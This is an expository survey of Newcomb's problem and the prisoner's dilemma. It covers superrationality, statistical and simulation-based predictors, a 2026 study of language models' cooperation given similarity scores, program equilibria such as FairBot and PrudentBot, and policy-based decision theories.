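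Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, uses Lewis's equivalence to argue that each side is partly right. Game theorists recommend defecting in a single dilemma and cooperating in one that repeats indefinitely, so a person should take both boxes if the problem arises once but only one box if it keeps recurring. This may explain why one-boxing appeals to people who are used to repeated dealings. It is unlikely to persuade a one-boxer, because game theorists base their advice for the single dilemma on the dominance argument, which she rejects.

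### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached the one-boxer's answer to the prisoner's dilemma by another route in 1983. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, quotes his central claim: "If reasoning dictates an answer, then everyone should independently come to that answer." Hofstadter called players who take this into account *superrational*. In a symmetric game, where the players have the same options and payoffs, they reason as follows:

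1. There is exactly one rational choice in this situation.
2. The other player is in the same situation and reasons as well as I do, so she will make that choice too.
3. So we will both cooperate or both defect.
4. Both cooperating gives me 3 and both defecting gives me 1, so the rational choice is to cooperate.

The argument doesn't require either player to influence the other. Two people who correctly add the same column of figures will likewise get the same total without communicating. Each player is trying to maximize her own payoff, not to be generous, and a superrational player would defect against an opponent she expected to defect regardless.

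Superrational players sometimes do better by randomizing. If each cooperates with probability *p*, using her own random device, each has an expected payoff of 3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)², or 1 + 3*p* − *p*². This is highest when *p* is 1, so they should always cooperate. But if the temptation payoff were 8 instead of 5, the expected payoff would be 1 + 6*p* − 4*p*², which is highest when *p* is 0.75. Each would then expect 3.25, more than the 3 she would get if both always cooperated.

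A defender of dominance can accept the first three steps of Hofstadter's argument. In standard game theory, two rational players also make the same choice, which is to defect. The defender objects to the fourth step, where the player picks between "we both cooperate" and "we both defect" as though these were her options. She chooses only her own act, and defecting is better for her whatever the other player chooses. Hofstadter could reply that a player who thinks of this reason to defect should expect the other to think of it too, but this reply again relies on what her choice indicates about the other's.

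The second step is also open to doubt, because it assumes that the players reason alike. The forum post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* claims that this follows from the usual stipulation that both players are rational, since they would then use identical ways of deciding. However, one-boxers and two-boxers have argued for decades about what rationality requires, and both groups consider themselves rational. A player who knows only that her opponent is rational does not know which group the opponent belongs to unless she has already decided which group is right. If she decides that dominance reasoning is right, she can infer from the same stipulation that both players will defect.

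### Predictable players in other games

Hofstadter's method cannot be applied directly when the players have different options or payoffs, because "the same choice" no longer has a clear meaning. Fourny extends it by assuming that each player is rational and correctly predicts the other, and that both would still be true if either chose differently. He allows no randomizing and no ties between outcomes. In one of his examples, the first number in each cell belongs to the row player:

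| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

For the row player, Bottom strictly dominates both other rows. The column player's best reply to Bottom is Right, so the row player gets 5 and the column player gets 6. Bottom and Right form the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player would gain by changing alone.

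Fourny's procedure instead eliminates outcomes that a player could have avoided. The row player can guarantee herself 5 by choosing Bottom, and the column player can guarantee herself 3 by choosing Right. Only three outcomes give both players at least that much: (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Once the other outcomes are eliminated, Top guarantees the row player 6 and Left guarantees the column player 8, which leaves only (6, 8). Both players do better there than in the Nash equilibrium, but the row player must choose a strictly dominated act. If the column player chooses Left, Bottom would give the row player 7.

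Fourny calls the surviving outcome a Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium. It doesn't always exist, but when it does, it is unique. No other outcome is then better for one player without being worse for the other. In a symmetric game, it is the outcome that Hofstadter's players would reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, the procedure first removes the two outcomes in which one player gets 0, then mutual defection, which leaves mutual cooperation.

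The procedure uses only the order of the payoffs, so it has no equivalent of the 5/7 threshold. It applies to players who predict each other perfectly, or who believe they do. Fourny notes that the belief is enough to produce the behavior even if it is false. But a player in the prisoner's dilemma who cooperates because of this belief gets 0 against someone who does not share it.

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, had already applied the idea to games in which players take turns. In one game, Peter can either walk away, which leaves both players with 0, or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can either cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and loses him 1. By the usual reasoning, Mary would cheat, so Peter walks away. But if Mary thinks Peter would have foreseen her cheating and walked away, she compares 1 for cooperating with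 0 for cheating. She therefore cooperates, and Peter can trust her.

Fourny and colleagues regard one-boxers and two-boxers as equally rational people who differ over whether to hold the past fixed when they consider acting differently. That doesn't describe every one-boxer. By the time Mary chooses, she knows that Peter has trusted her, so her choice is no longer evidence about what he did. Under EDT, she should therefore cheat and take 2, just as she should under CDT. Someone who thinks she should cooperate needs a reason for her to choose as though Peter's decision were still open.

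### Players who know the other's move

Knowing the other player's move also affects what people choose in experiments. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, found that many people violate Savage's sure-thing principle in the prisoner's dilemma. These people defected whether they were told that the opponent had defected or cooperated, but they cooperated when they did not know the opponent's move.

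Shafir and Tversky concluded that people who are uncertain often fail to think through each possibility, and they explain one-boxing in Newcomb's problem the same way. On this view, a one-boxer would take both boxes if she knew the opaque box was full, and also if she knew it was empty, but she does not work through the two cases when she doesn't know. Tversky and Shafir's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992) reports that people follow the sure-thing principle once they are aware of what they would prefer given each outcome, which offers some support for this explanation.

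However, EDT recommends the same pattern in the prisoner's dilemma to someone who thinks the other player is similar to her. Once she knows the other's move, her choice is no longer evidence about it, so she should defect, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperated and 1 instead of 0 if the other defected. When she doesn't know the move and believes the other will match hers 90% of the time, she should cooperate, because her expected payoff is 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. So a subject who switches may have reasoned carelessly or may have carefully followed EDT. To tell which, an experimenter would need to know how strongly she thought her choice indicated the other's. Pointing out to subjects what they prefer in each case isn't a neutral test either, because it leads them through the dominance argument.

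Even if most subjects were careful evidentialists, a causal theorist could still say they were making a mistake, and an evidentialist could say the same of people who always defect. Similarly, the nearly even split Nozick reported over Newcomb's problem shows that both arguments are persuasive but doesn't show which one is sound.

### Language models told that they are similar

Researchers can control a player's beliefs about how similar the other player is more directly when the players are large language models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They instructed each model to maximize its own points. They also gave it a score from 0% to 100% for how similarly the two players reasoned about the same strategic problem, and told it that the other player had the same information.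 The model answered with a probability for each act, and the researchers collected ten answers for each condition.

When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score in the prompt, the models differed widely:

- Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
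- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, with a rate of 70%, and stopped cooperating altogether at higher scores.
- GPT-4o mixed the two acts at every score and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

The models' written reasoning suggests why a rising score had such different effects. In some answers, the models treated the score *s* as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is better when *s* exceeds 50%. *s* differs from *r* because, on these assumptions, the other player matches cooperation with probability *s* but always matches defection. At the break-even point, the average reliability is therefore (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 75%, the same threshold that the general formula gives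 for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Other answers started from the same similarity but concluded the opposite. In one answer at 100%, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that defection was dominant for both players, that the other player would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. As with Hofstadter's argument, the premise that the players will choose alike does not determine what they should choose.

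Kundu and colleagues also used another language model to classify the written reasoning. Maximizing one's own payoff was an important consideration throughout, and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the answers. This makes it unlikely that the models cooperated mainly out of kindness, although written reasoning may not fully describe how a model reached its answer.

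The choices also changed with the payoffs, as such a calculation would imply. When the researchers added 3 points to a player's payoff whenever the other cooperated, the break-even score fell to 20%, and several models began to cooperate at lower scores. Gemini 3 Flash switched more sharply from defecting to cooperating when it used more reasoning. But when the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of *difference*, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected. The researchers tested mostly inexpensive models at a low reasoning setting, so stronger ones may behave differently.

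Kundu and colleagues measured how similar the models actually were by comparing their answers on existing question sets. One set, written by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, tests how models reason about Newcomb-like problems. Models that played after seeing a score based on their agreement on a sample of these questions earned 1.43 points on average, where constant mutual defection would earn 1 and constant mutual cooperation 2. The average was 1.73 when the score was based on moral questions, and only 1.02 when it was based on very difficult academic questions, on which the models often disagreed.

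These averages revive the argument from wealth, but a two-boxer can reply as usual that each cooperator would have earned one more point by defecting against the same opponent. Kundu and colleagues also cite research by Oesterheld's group and by the AI company Anthropic in which more capable models gave answers more favorable to EDT. This finding does not help much, because it would support EDT only if skill at problems with checkable answers carried over to a dispute in which people cannot agree on how to check the answer.

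Some of the cooperation is hard to defend on either theory. In another condition, the prompt stated that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized such a score as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. Matching coin tosses are no evidence about how another player will choose in a prisoner's dilemma. An evidentialist who understood where the score came from would ignore it, and would defect unless she had some other reason to think the players alike.

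## How the predictor works: statistics, simulation and reading the program

We can't tell why a predictor has been right 90% of the time from its record alone. The explanations Mackie considered in 1977 were mostly trickery, luck or magic. Later writers have examined predictors that use statistics about similar people, simulate the agent, or read the program that will make the decision. These methods lead to different conclusions about dominance because they differ in whether the agent's choice can affect the prediction.

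### Prediction from statistics

Ahmed, who defends one-boxing, has written that no real person will ever face Newcomb's problem. The statistician Radford Neal disagrees in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). His predictor sorts people into categories, such as people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. The method works if one-boxing is more common in some categories than in others, as most human habits are.

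In one of Neal's examples, 80% of the players belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. Suppose the predictor expects two-boxing from everyone in the large group and one-boxing from everyone in the small one. He is then right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If he also predicts one-boxing for about 14% of the large group, chosen at random, he is right 77% of the time whichever choice a player makes. An example with three groups reaches about 71%. In another, every one-boxer belongs to a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and accuracy reaches 94% even though 60% of that group take both boxes. Neal invented these proportions to illustrate the method, but all the resulting accuracies are far above the break-even figure of 50.05%.

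The predictor cannot learn the real proportions by asking, since people may not do what they say they would. In Neal's scheme, he runs trial rounds in which he lies about his accuracy and records what people do. If their choices don't allow the accuracy he announced, he announces a lower figure to a new group, and continues until the announced and achievable accuracy match. After that he can tell players the truth. The scheme would be expensive and unethical, but it needs no new technology.

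There is a little evidence that a program could predict people's choices from their earlier answers. Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a program had done this for a Newcomb problem, using their answers from the same session, and that 92% of the people who took only the opaque box had found the prize in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. Sixty-five percent took only the opaque box. The program didn't exist and the stakes were about a dollar. But Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly classified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

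It is harder to give a player reason to apply the predictor's accuracy to her own case. If she knows her category and what he predicts for it, she already knows how likely the opaque box is to be full. Her choice then gives her no further evidence, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. In a story Neal discusses, the predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy, and she knows that nearly all her classmates take both boxes. She can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses.

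The two theories disagree only if the player lacks some of this information. She may not know her category, which is plausible if it depends on brain volume or gene variants, or she may not know what people in her category usually do. Neal proves that if nothing she knows distinguishes one category from another, she should trust the prediction as much as an outsider would. If she knows more, her estimate can differ. In one of his calculations, a predictor is right 70% of the time overall, but a player who knows that she belongs to a category containing a fifth of the population should estimate 63% for herself. Neal considers private knowledge the biggest threat to his scheme. For instance, a player who thinks of an argument for taking both boxes that seems unusually clever may doubt that any statistic predicted it.

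### One prediction for everybody

Neal argues that a player facing this predictor should take both boxes. To make the causal reasoning easier to see, he describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes one prediction for a whole population. If most people would take one box, the predictor fills everyone's opaque box, and otherwise it leaves them all empty. The players know that 90% of them choose the same way, but not which way.

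Consider a player who regards herself as typical and initially thinks the two possible majorities equally likely. If she takes one box, the probability that the box is full is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If she takes both, the same calculation gives a 90% probability that the box is empty. These are the probabilities of the original problem, so EDT again values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. Yet two-boxers always do better than the one-boxers in their own population. They get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the boxes are full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if they are empty, so the objection that two-boxers end up poorer fails within any one population.

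However, an evidentialist can bring back the argument from wealth by looking at many populations of equal size. Suppose half are 90% one-boxers and half are 90% two-boxers. Nine out of ten one-boxers then live where the boxes are full, so one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Neal accepts a similar point about cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, but replies that a player has no control over which group she belongs to. This is the two-boxers' old reply about unequal opportunities, and it still depends on the causal condition.

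Neal's main argument is about common causes of the player's choice and the prediction. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor might use church membership, library records or bowling scores. A player there has little idea what connects her choice to the prediction. Neal argues that if she knew all the causes, she would see that she should take both boxes, just as a person who enjoys smoking should smoke if the only link between smoking and cancer is a shared genetic cause. Since this is true whatever the causes are, she should also take both boxes when she doesn't know them. He suspects that one-boxers overlook this because there are so many possible causes.

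Ahmed rejects this type of argument because learning the causes changes the problem. The player's choice is evidence about the box only until she learns them, so she can consistently take one box if she doesn't know the causes and two if she does. Neal answers with a version of the smoking case in which someone can pay to learn whether she has the harmful condition. He thinks EDT would recommend paying and then smoking regardless of the result, which he finds clearly irrational.

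With the figures used here for Newcomb's problem, EDT has a different difficulty. Suppose a test would reveal whether the opaque box is full or empty, that the two are equally likely beforehand, and that taking the test is not evidence of either. An agent who follows EDT would take both boxes whatever the test showed, so taking the test is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. Taking one box without the test is worth $900,000. Under EDT she should refuse the test even if it is free, and an evidentialist has to explain why it is rational to turn down free information.

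### Why Neal recommends defection

Neal thinks the prisoner's dilemma is more like his impersonal version of Newcomb's problem than the original. Lewis treated each prisoner as a replica of the other, but the other prisoner would be just as good a replica of any similar stranger, so nobody is predicting this prisoner in particular. Her choice is evidence of what the other prisoner will do only because it is evidence of how many people like her cooperate.

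With Newcomb's payoffs, EDT recommends cooperation on very little evidence. By Neal's calculation, it does so unless she already has as much information as she would get from watching about 1,000 such people, half of whom cooperated. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, much more evidence is needed. Suppose she starts out considering every possible share of cooperators equally likely. Counting her own choice as one observation, she should put the probability that the other cooperates at two thirds if she cooperates and one third if she defects. The reliability is then about 67%, just below the threshold of 5/7. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2 and defecting about 2.33, so EDT also recommends defecting. For EDT to recommend cooperating, she needs a more specific reason to think that this opponent resembles her.

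Neal recommends defection in any case, because neither player controls what the other does. If people from one population meet in random pairs, defectors do better on average than cooperators, whatever share of the population cooperates. He thinks people resist this conclusion for moral reasons, because the problem assumes players who care nothing about each other. He may be right about many people, but this does not answer Hofstadter, whose players cooperate to increase their own payoffs.

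Neal also describes an election in which EDT has a strange implication. Tolerant people tend to support the liberal candidate and conscientious people the conservative one. One voter is both tolerant and conscientious, and she supports the liberal. She takes her own decision to vote as evidence that other conscientious people will vote, and most of them support the conservative. Under EDT, it can therefore be rational for her to stay at home even if voting takes almost no effort. Under CDT, it may also be rational for her to stay at home if voting is a nuisance, but not because her vote would be evidence about how other people will vote.

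### Prediction by simulation

Neal doubts that statistics could make a predictor almost infallible. A player's choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or whether her pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. To be right nearly every time, the predictor would have to measure her brain and surroundings in detail and simulate her deliberation before he filled the box. Lewis suggested in 1979 that a predictor might use a replica of the agent. If the simulated player has the same thoughts and experiences as the real one, a deliberating player cannot tell which of the two she is, and Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others did not notice this.

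Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, had already discussed this possibility, as had the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It matters because the copy's choice comes before the predictor fills the box and determines what he puts in it:

| | She is the real player | She is the simulated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of taking one box instead of two | The real player gets $1,000 less | The real player gets $1,000,000 more |

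Let *p* be her probability of being the copy, and suppose that she cares about the real player's money either way. With *M* for the million and *K* for the thousand, CDT favors one-boxing when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*K*

*p* > *K* / (*M* + *K*) = 1,000 / 1,001,000, or about 0.001.

Neal sets *p* at one half, so the expected value of one-boxing is $499,500 higher than that of two-boxing. The calculation counts only what her choice might cause, not what it is evidence for. It is also consistent with the principle of causal dominance, because the contents of the box are no longer causally independent of her choice. As far as she knows, she may be determining them now.

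Neal assumes an almost perfect simulation, but the result also holds for a predictor who is right only 90% of the time. Suppose the copy always chooses as the real player does, but an assistant fills the box wrongly one time in ten. The copy's one-boxing then raises the probability of the million from 10% to 90%, an expected gain of $800,000, and the threshold for *p* rises only to about 0.00125.

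Neal thinks this explains why one-boxing seems so attractive when the predictor is nearly perfect. Only simulation could make him that accurate, and if he uses simulation, CDT recommends one box too. The attraction is therefore not evidence for EDT.

### What the simulation argument assumes

The argument depends on functionalism, the view that a mind consists in how a system works and not in what it is made of. If the simulation has no experiences, a player who is sure she has experiences can conclude that she is real. Neal thinks she should then treat the prediction like a statistical one and take both boxes.

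It also depends on what she would want if she were the copy. The copy receives no money and will probably cease to exist once it has chosen. If she would not care about the real player in that case, only the possibility that she is real should affect her choice, and CDT again favors two-boxing. Neal finds such indifference bizarre. He argues that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her exact present self would have no reason to care about her own future. One could object that her future self will develop out of her present self, while the real player will not develop out of the copy. But even slight concern for the real player is enough, because if she is equally likely to be either, CDT favors one-boxing as long as she values a dollar for the real player at more than a tenth of a cent.

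Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, and nobody knows whether a less exact copy would reliably make the same choice. Computer programs are easy to copy, so a predictor could perfectly predict what an artificial player in a closed environment would do. Neal regards this case as a separate problem, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.

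The most obvious objection is that the argument changes the problem. Nozick's agent knows that the predictor has already filled the boxes or left them empty, but a player who may be a copy does not. Neal accepts that people may reject the simulation case for this reason, but says they must then give up the idea of a nearly perfect predictor. He also mentions, but sets aside, the worry that someone who takes seriously the possibility that she is a simulation might wonder whether there is any real player or money.

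A harder case for Neal is a predictor whose model of the player is very accurate but not conscious. He admits that nobody understands consciousness well enough to say whether this is possible. If it is possible, the player can know that she is real and still face a nearly perfect predictor. One-boxers and two-boxers would then disagree exactly as they did about Nozick's alien, who measured brain states.

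### Several simulations

A predictor with an imperfect simulation might run it several times and go by the majority. Neal considers three runs, where a player who could be any of the three copies or the real player has a 3/4 probability of being a copy. If every version of her is certain to take one box, no copy can change the result alone, because the other two will outvote it. Her choice can then affect only whether she gets the $1,000, so taking both boxes looks better.

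Suppose each version takes one box with probability *x*. A copy's choice matters only if the other two copies disagree, which has a probability of 2*x*(1 − *x*). By causal reasoning, the player is indifferent between the two acts when the possible gain and loss from one-boxing are equal:

3/4 × 2*x*(1 − *x*) × $1,000,000 = 1/4 × $1,000

*x*(1 − *x*) = 1/6,000.

The stable solution is *x* = 0.99983, which also maximizes the real player's expected winnings. She wins only eight cents more on average than by always taking one box. If the transparent box held $100,000, the best value of *x* would be about 0.983 and the gain about $843. Neal considers even eight cents enough to refute the idea that the player and her copies are one person making one choice, because they do best when they can choose differently.

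Nozick's rule against randomizing would prevent this, but Neal regards it as an arbitrary restriction on a strategy that people commonly use in games.

### Betting on the predictor

The method of prediction also affects a case that Ahmed uses against causal theorists. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is empty and the opaque one holds $100 or nothing. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the player must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that he was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that he was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are:

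| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is right 90% of the time, then once she has chosen her boxes, betting that he was right gains her $15 on average and betting that he was wrong loses her $15. CDT therefore tells her to bet that he was right. But whichever boxes she took, another plan would have earned her exactly $50 more, whichever prediction he had made. Two-boxers tell one-boxers that they could have done better whatever the predictor did, and Ahmed argues that causal theorists are open to the same complaint.

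Neal replies that statistics could not produce a reliable predictor in this case. A player who uses CDT to choose a whole plan will hesitate between the two undominated plans, both of which include betting that the predictor was wrong. The more she leans toward taking both boxes, the more she expects the predictor to have foreseen it, and the better taking one box looks. Neal imagines her pressing a button to switch between the two choices until a timer stops at a moment she cannot foresee, so her final choice is effectively random and cannot be predicted from facts about her background. Only a nearly perfect simulation could predict it, and in that case both theories recommend taking one box and betting that the predictor was right.

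This reply assumes that she keeps reconsidering until the end. If she gave up and followed some habit, the predictor might be able to predict the habit from statistics. Neal leaves open whether his argument also applies to other unstable cases.

### Programs that read each other

A predictor need not simulate or measure anything if the players are computer programs and each can read the other's code. Three simple programs for the prisoner's dilemma are DefectBot, which always defects, CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and CliqueBot, which cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. With the usual payoffs, the program in each row earns:

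| | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 1 | 5 | 3 |

CliqueBot does as well as DefectBot against the first two opponents and better against a copy of itself, so among these programs it weakly dominates DefectBot. This doesn't hold for every possible opponent. Against a program that cooperates only with DefectBot, DefectBot would earn 5 and CliqueBot 1.

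Defecting is still the dominant *action*. But a person who submits a program can affect the opposing program's action, because that program reads hers. She therefore can't treat the opponent's action as a causally independent state, though she can treat the opponent's code as one if its author has already submitted it. This means she can properly compare programs within a column of this table. Under CDT, she should prefer CliqueBot to DefectBot if these are the only possible opponents and there is some chance of meeting another CliqueBot.

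Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* in 2004 for a pair of programs where neither author would gain by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium. Each earns 3, and an author who submitted anything else would get 1 if her program defected and 0 if it cooperated. Two DefectBots, which earn 1 each, are also a program equilibrium, so letting the programs read each other makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

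The idea predates the term. In the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore considered players who exchange complete descriptions of their programs before a game, though he thought it irrational to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Two papers listed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) each described a program that works like CliqueBot: R. Preston McAfee's "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions" (1984) and J. V. Howard's "Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" (1988). Such a program must refer to its own code, which a standard technique in computer science makes possible.

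But CliqueBot is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a program that differs from CliqueBot only by a comment in its code. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but CliqueBot defects against it. Having each program simulate the other doesn't solve the problem, because each simulation would have to contain another, and so on forever.

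### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced simulation with proof. Its program FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs and proofs.

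When two FairBots meet, each searches for a proof about the other. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that this circularity doesn't stop them. By this theorem, whenever Peano arithmetic can prove the statement "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P* itself.

Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The symbol □ means "there is a proof that". The argument then goes as follows:

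1. The first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the second does, so □*B* → *A*. Likewise, □*A* → *B*. Peano arithmetic can prove both facts from the programs' code.
2. So if *A* and *B* are both provable, both are true: (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*).
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would yield a proof of each part: □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*).
4. Combining these gives □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
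5. This has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so Peano arithmetic proves "*A* and *B*".
6. Each FairBot's search therefore succeeds, both cooperate, and each earns 3.

The pair cooperates because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect, even though mutual defection looks equally consistent at first. Vladimir Slepnev proved the result first, in an unpublished draft.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the same assumption when it presents two FairBots as a program equilibrium. An author who instead submitted a program that defected against FairBot would get 1 instead of 3, because FairBot would find no proof of cooperation and would defect too.

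Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot can cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own, even those in another programming language. The idealized version may search forever for a proof, but Barasz and colleagues explain that a version with a high enough limit on proof length also cooperates with itself.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, earning 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 5. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

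For the second test, PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to show that Peano arithmetic contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot needs the assumption of consistency, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot to FairBot but do not claim it is the best possible program, because they found several obstacles to defining "best" for programs of this type.

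### A tentative proposal from 2026

FairBot defects by default when it fails to find a proof of cooperation. *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (November 2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong user transhumanist_atom_understander, objected to this default and proposed that a program search for reasons to cooperate and reasons to defect at the same time. The program would go through all proofs in order and act on whichever reason it proved first. The author called the first version a dead end. It cooperated with itself but ran forever against DefectBot.

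A version that can also decide to defect followed in December, in *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (2026). It stops in either of two cases:

- It cooperates on proving that there is a proof of its opponent's cooperation.
- It defects on proving that a proof of its opponent's defection comes earlier in the order than any proof of its own defection.

This program cooperates with itself and defects against DefectBot, but like the original FairBot it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Its author found the two conditions by brute-force search and has no rationale for them. The software used to check the results ran out of time on the match between two copies of the program, and the author completed the argument for that case with a lemma found by the AI model Claude.

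## Choosing a policy instead of an action, from the 1980s

Since the 1980s some philosophers have argued that a person facing a predictor should work out which policy is best, meaning which rule for what to do in each situation she may meet, and then do what that policy prescribes. They argue this because the predictor responds to how she is disposed to choose. Her position is much like that of someone who submits a program to play against programs that will read it. That person has to compare whole programs, because the opponent responds to the code and not just to the move it produces.

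### Constrained maximization and rational irrationality

The philosopher David Gauthier applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer* always does what is best for her given what she expects others to do, so she defects. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty.

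Suppose, with invented rates of recognition, that half of a population is of each type. Two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate 90% of the time, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximizer passes for a constrained one 10% of the time, and then gets 5 while the other player gets 0. The average payoffs are:

- Constrained: 0.5 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 1.85
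- Straightforward: 0.5 × (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2

At these rates, constrained maximizers do better as long as they make up more than a fifteenth of the population.

Gauthier concluded that a rational person would choose to become a constrained maximizer. But when two constrained maximizers meet, each would still gain 2 by defecting. To justify cooperating anyway, he held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when another act would gain more.

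Derek Parfit rejected that step. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he described a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer move him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is not. Parfit later used cases of this kind against Gauthier. Lewis made the same point when he remarked that Newcomb's predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality. Both sides can agree about which disposition leads to better outcomes and still disagree about whether that makes the act rational.

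### Both boxes transparent

Newcomb's original problem is a poor test of the policy view, because EDT also recommends taking one box. The two give different recommendations in a version with transparent boxes, which the AI researchers Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, take from a 2006 book by Gary Drescher. The agent sees what is in both boxes before she chooses. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if he expects her to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the large box full.

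Taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the large box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. So two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever she sees, and CDT recommends it. EDT does too, because her choice is no evidence about contents she can already see.

There are four policies she might have. The table gives their expected payoffs against a predictor who is never wrong about how she would respond to a full box, and against one who is right 90% of the time:

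| Policy | Never wrong | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One box if full, one box if empty | $1,000,000 | $900,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $900,100 |
| Both if full, one box if empty | $0 | $100,100 |
| Both if full, both if empty | $1,000 | $101,000 |

The second policy is the best. Against the 90% predictor, it earns the million nine times in ten and $1,000 otherwise. An agent who always takes the best action given what she sees follows the fourth policy, which earns about a ninth as much on average.

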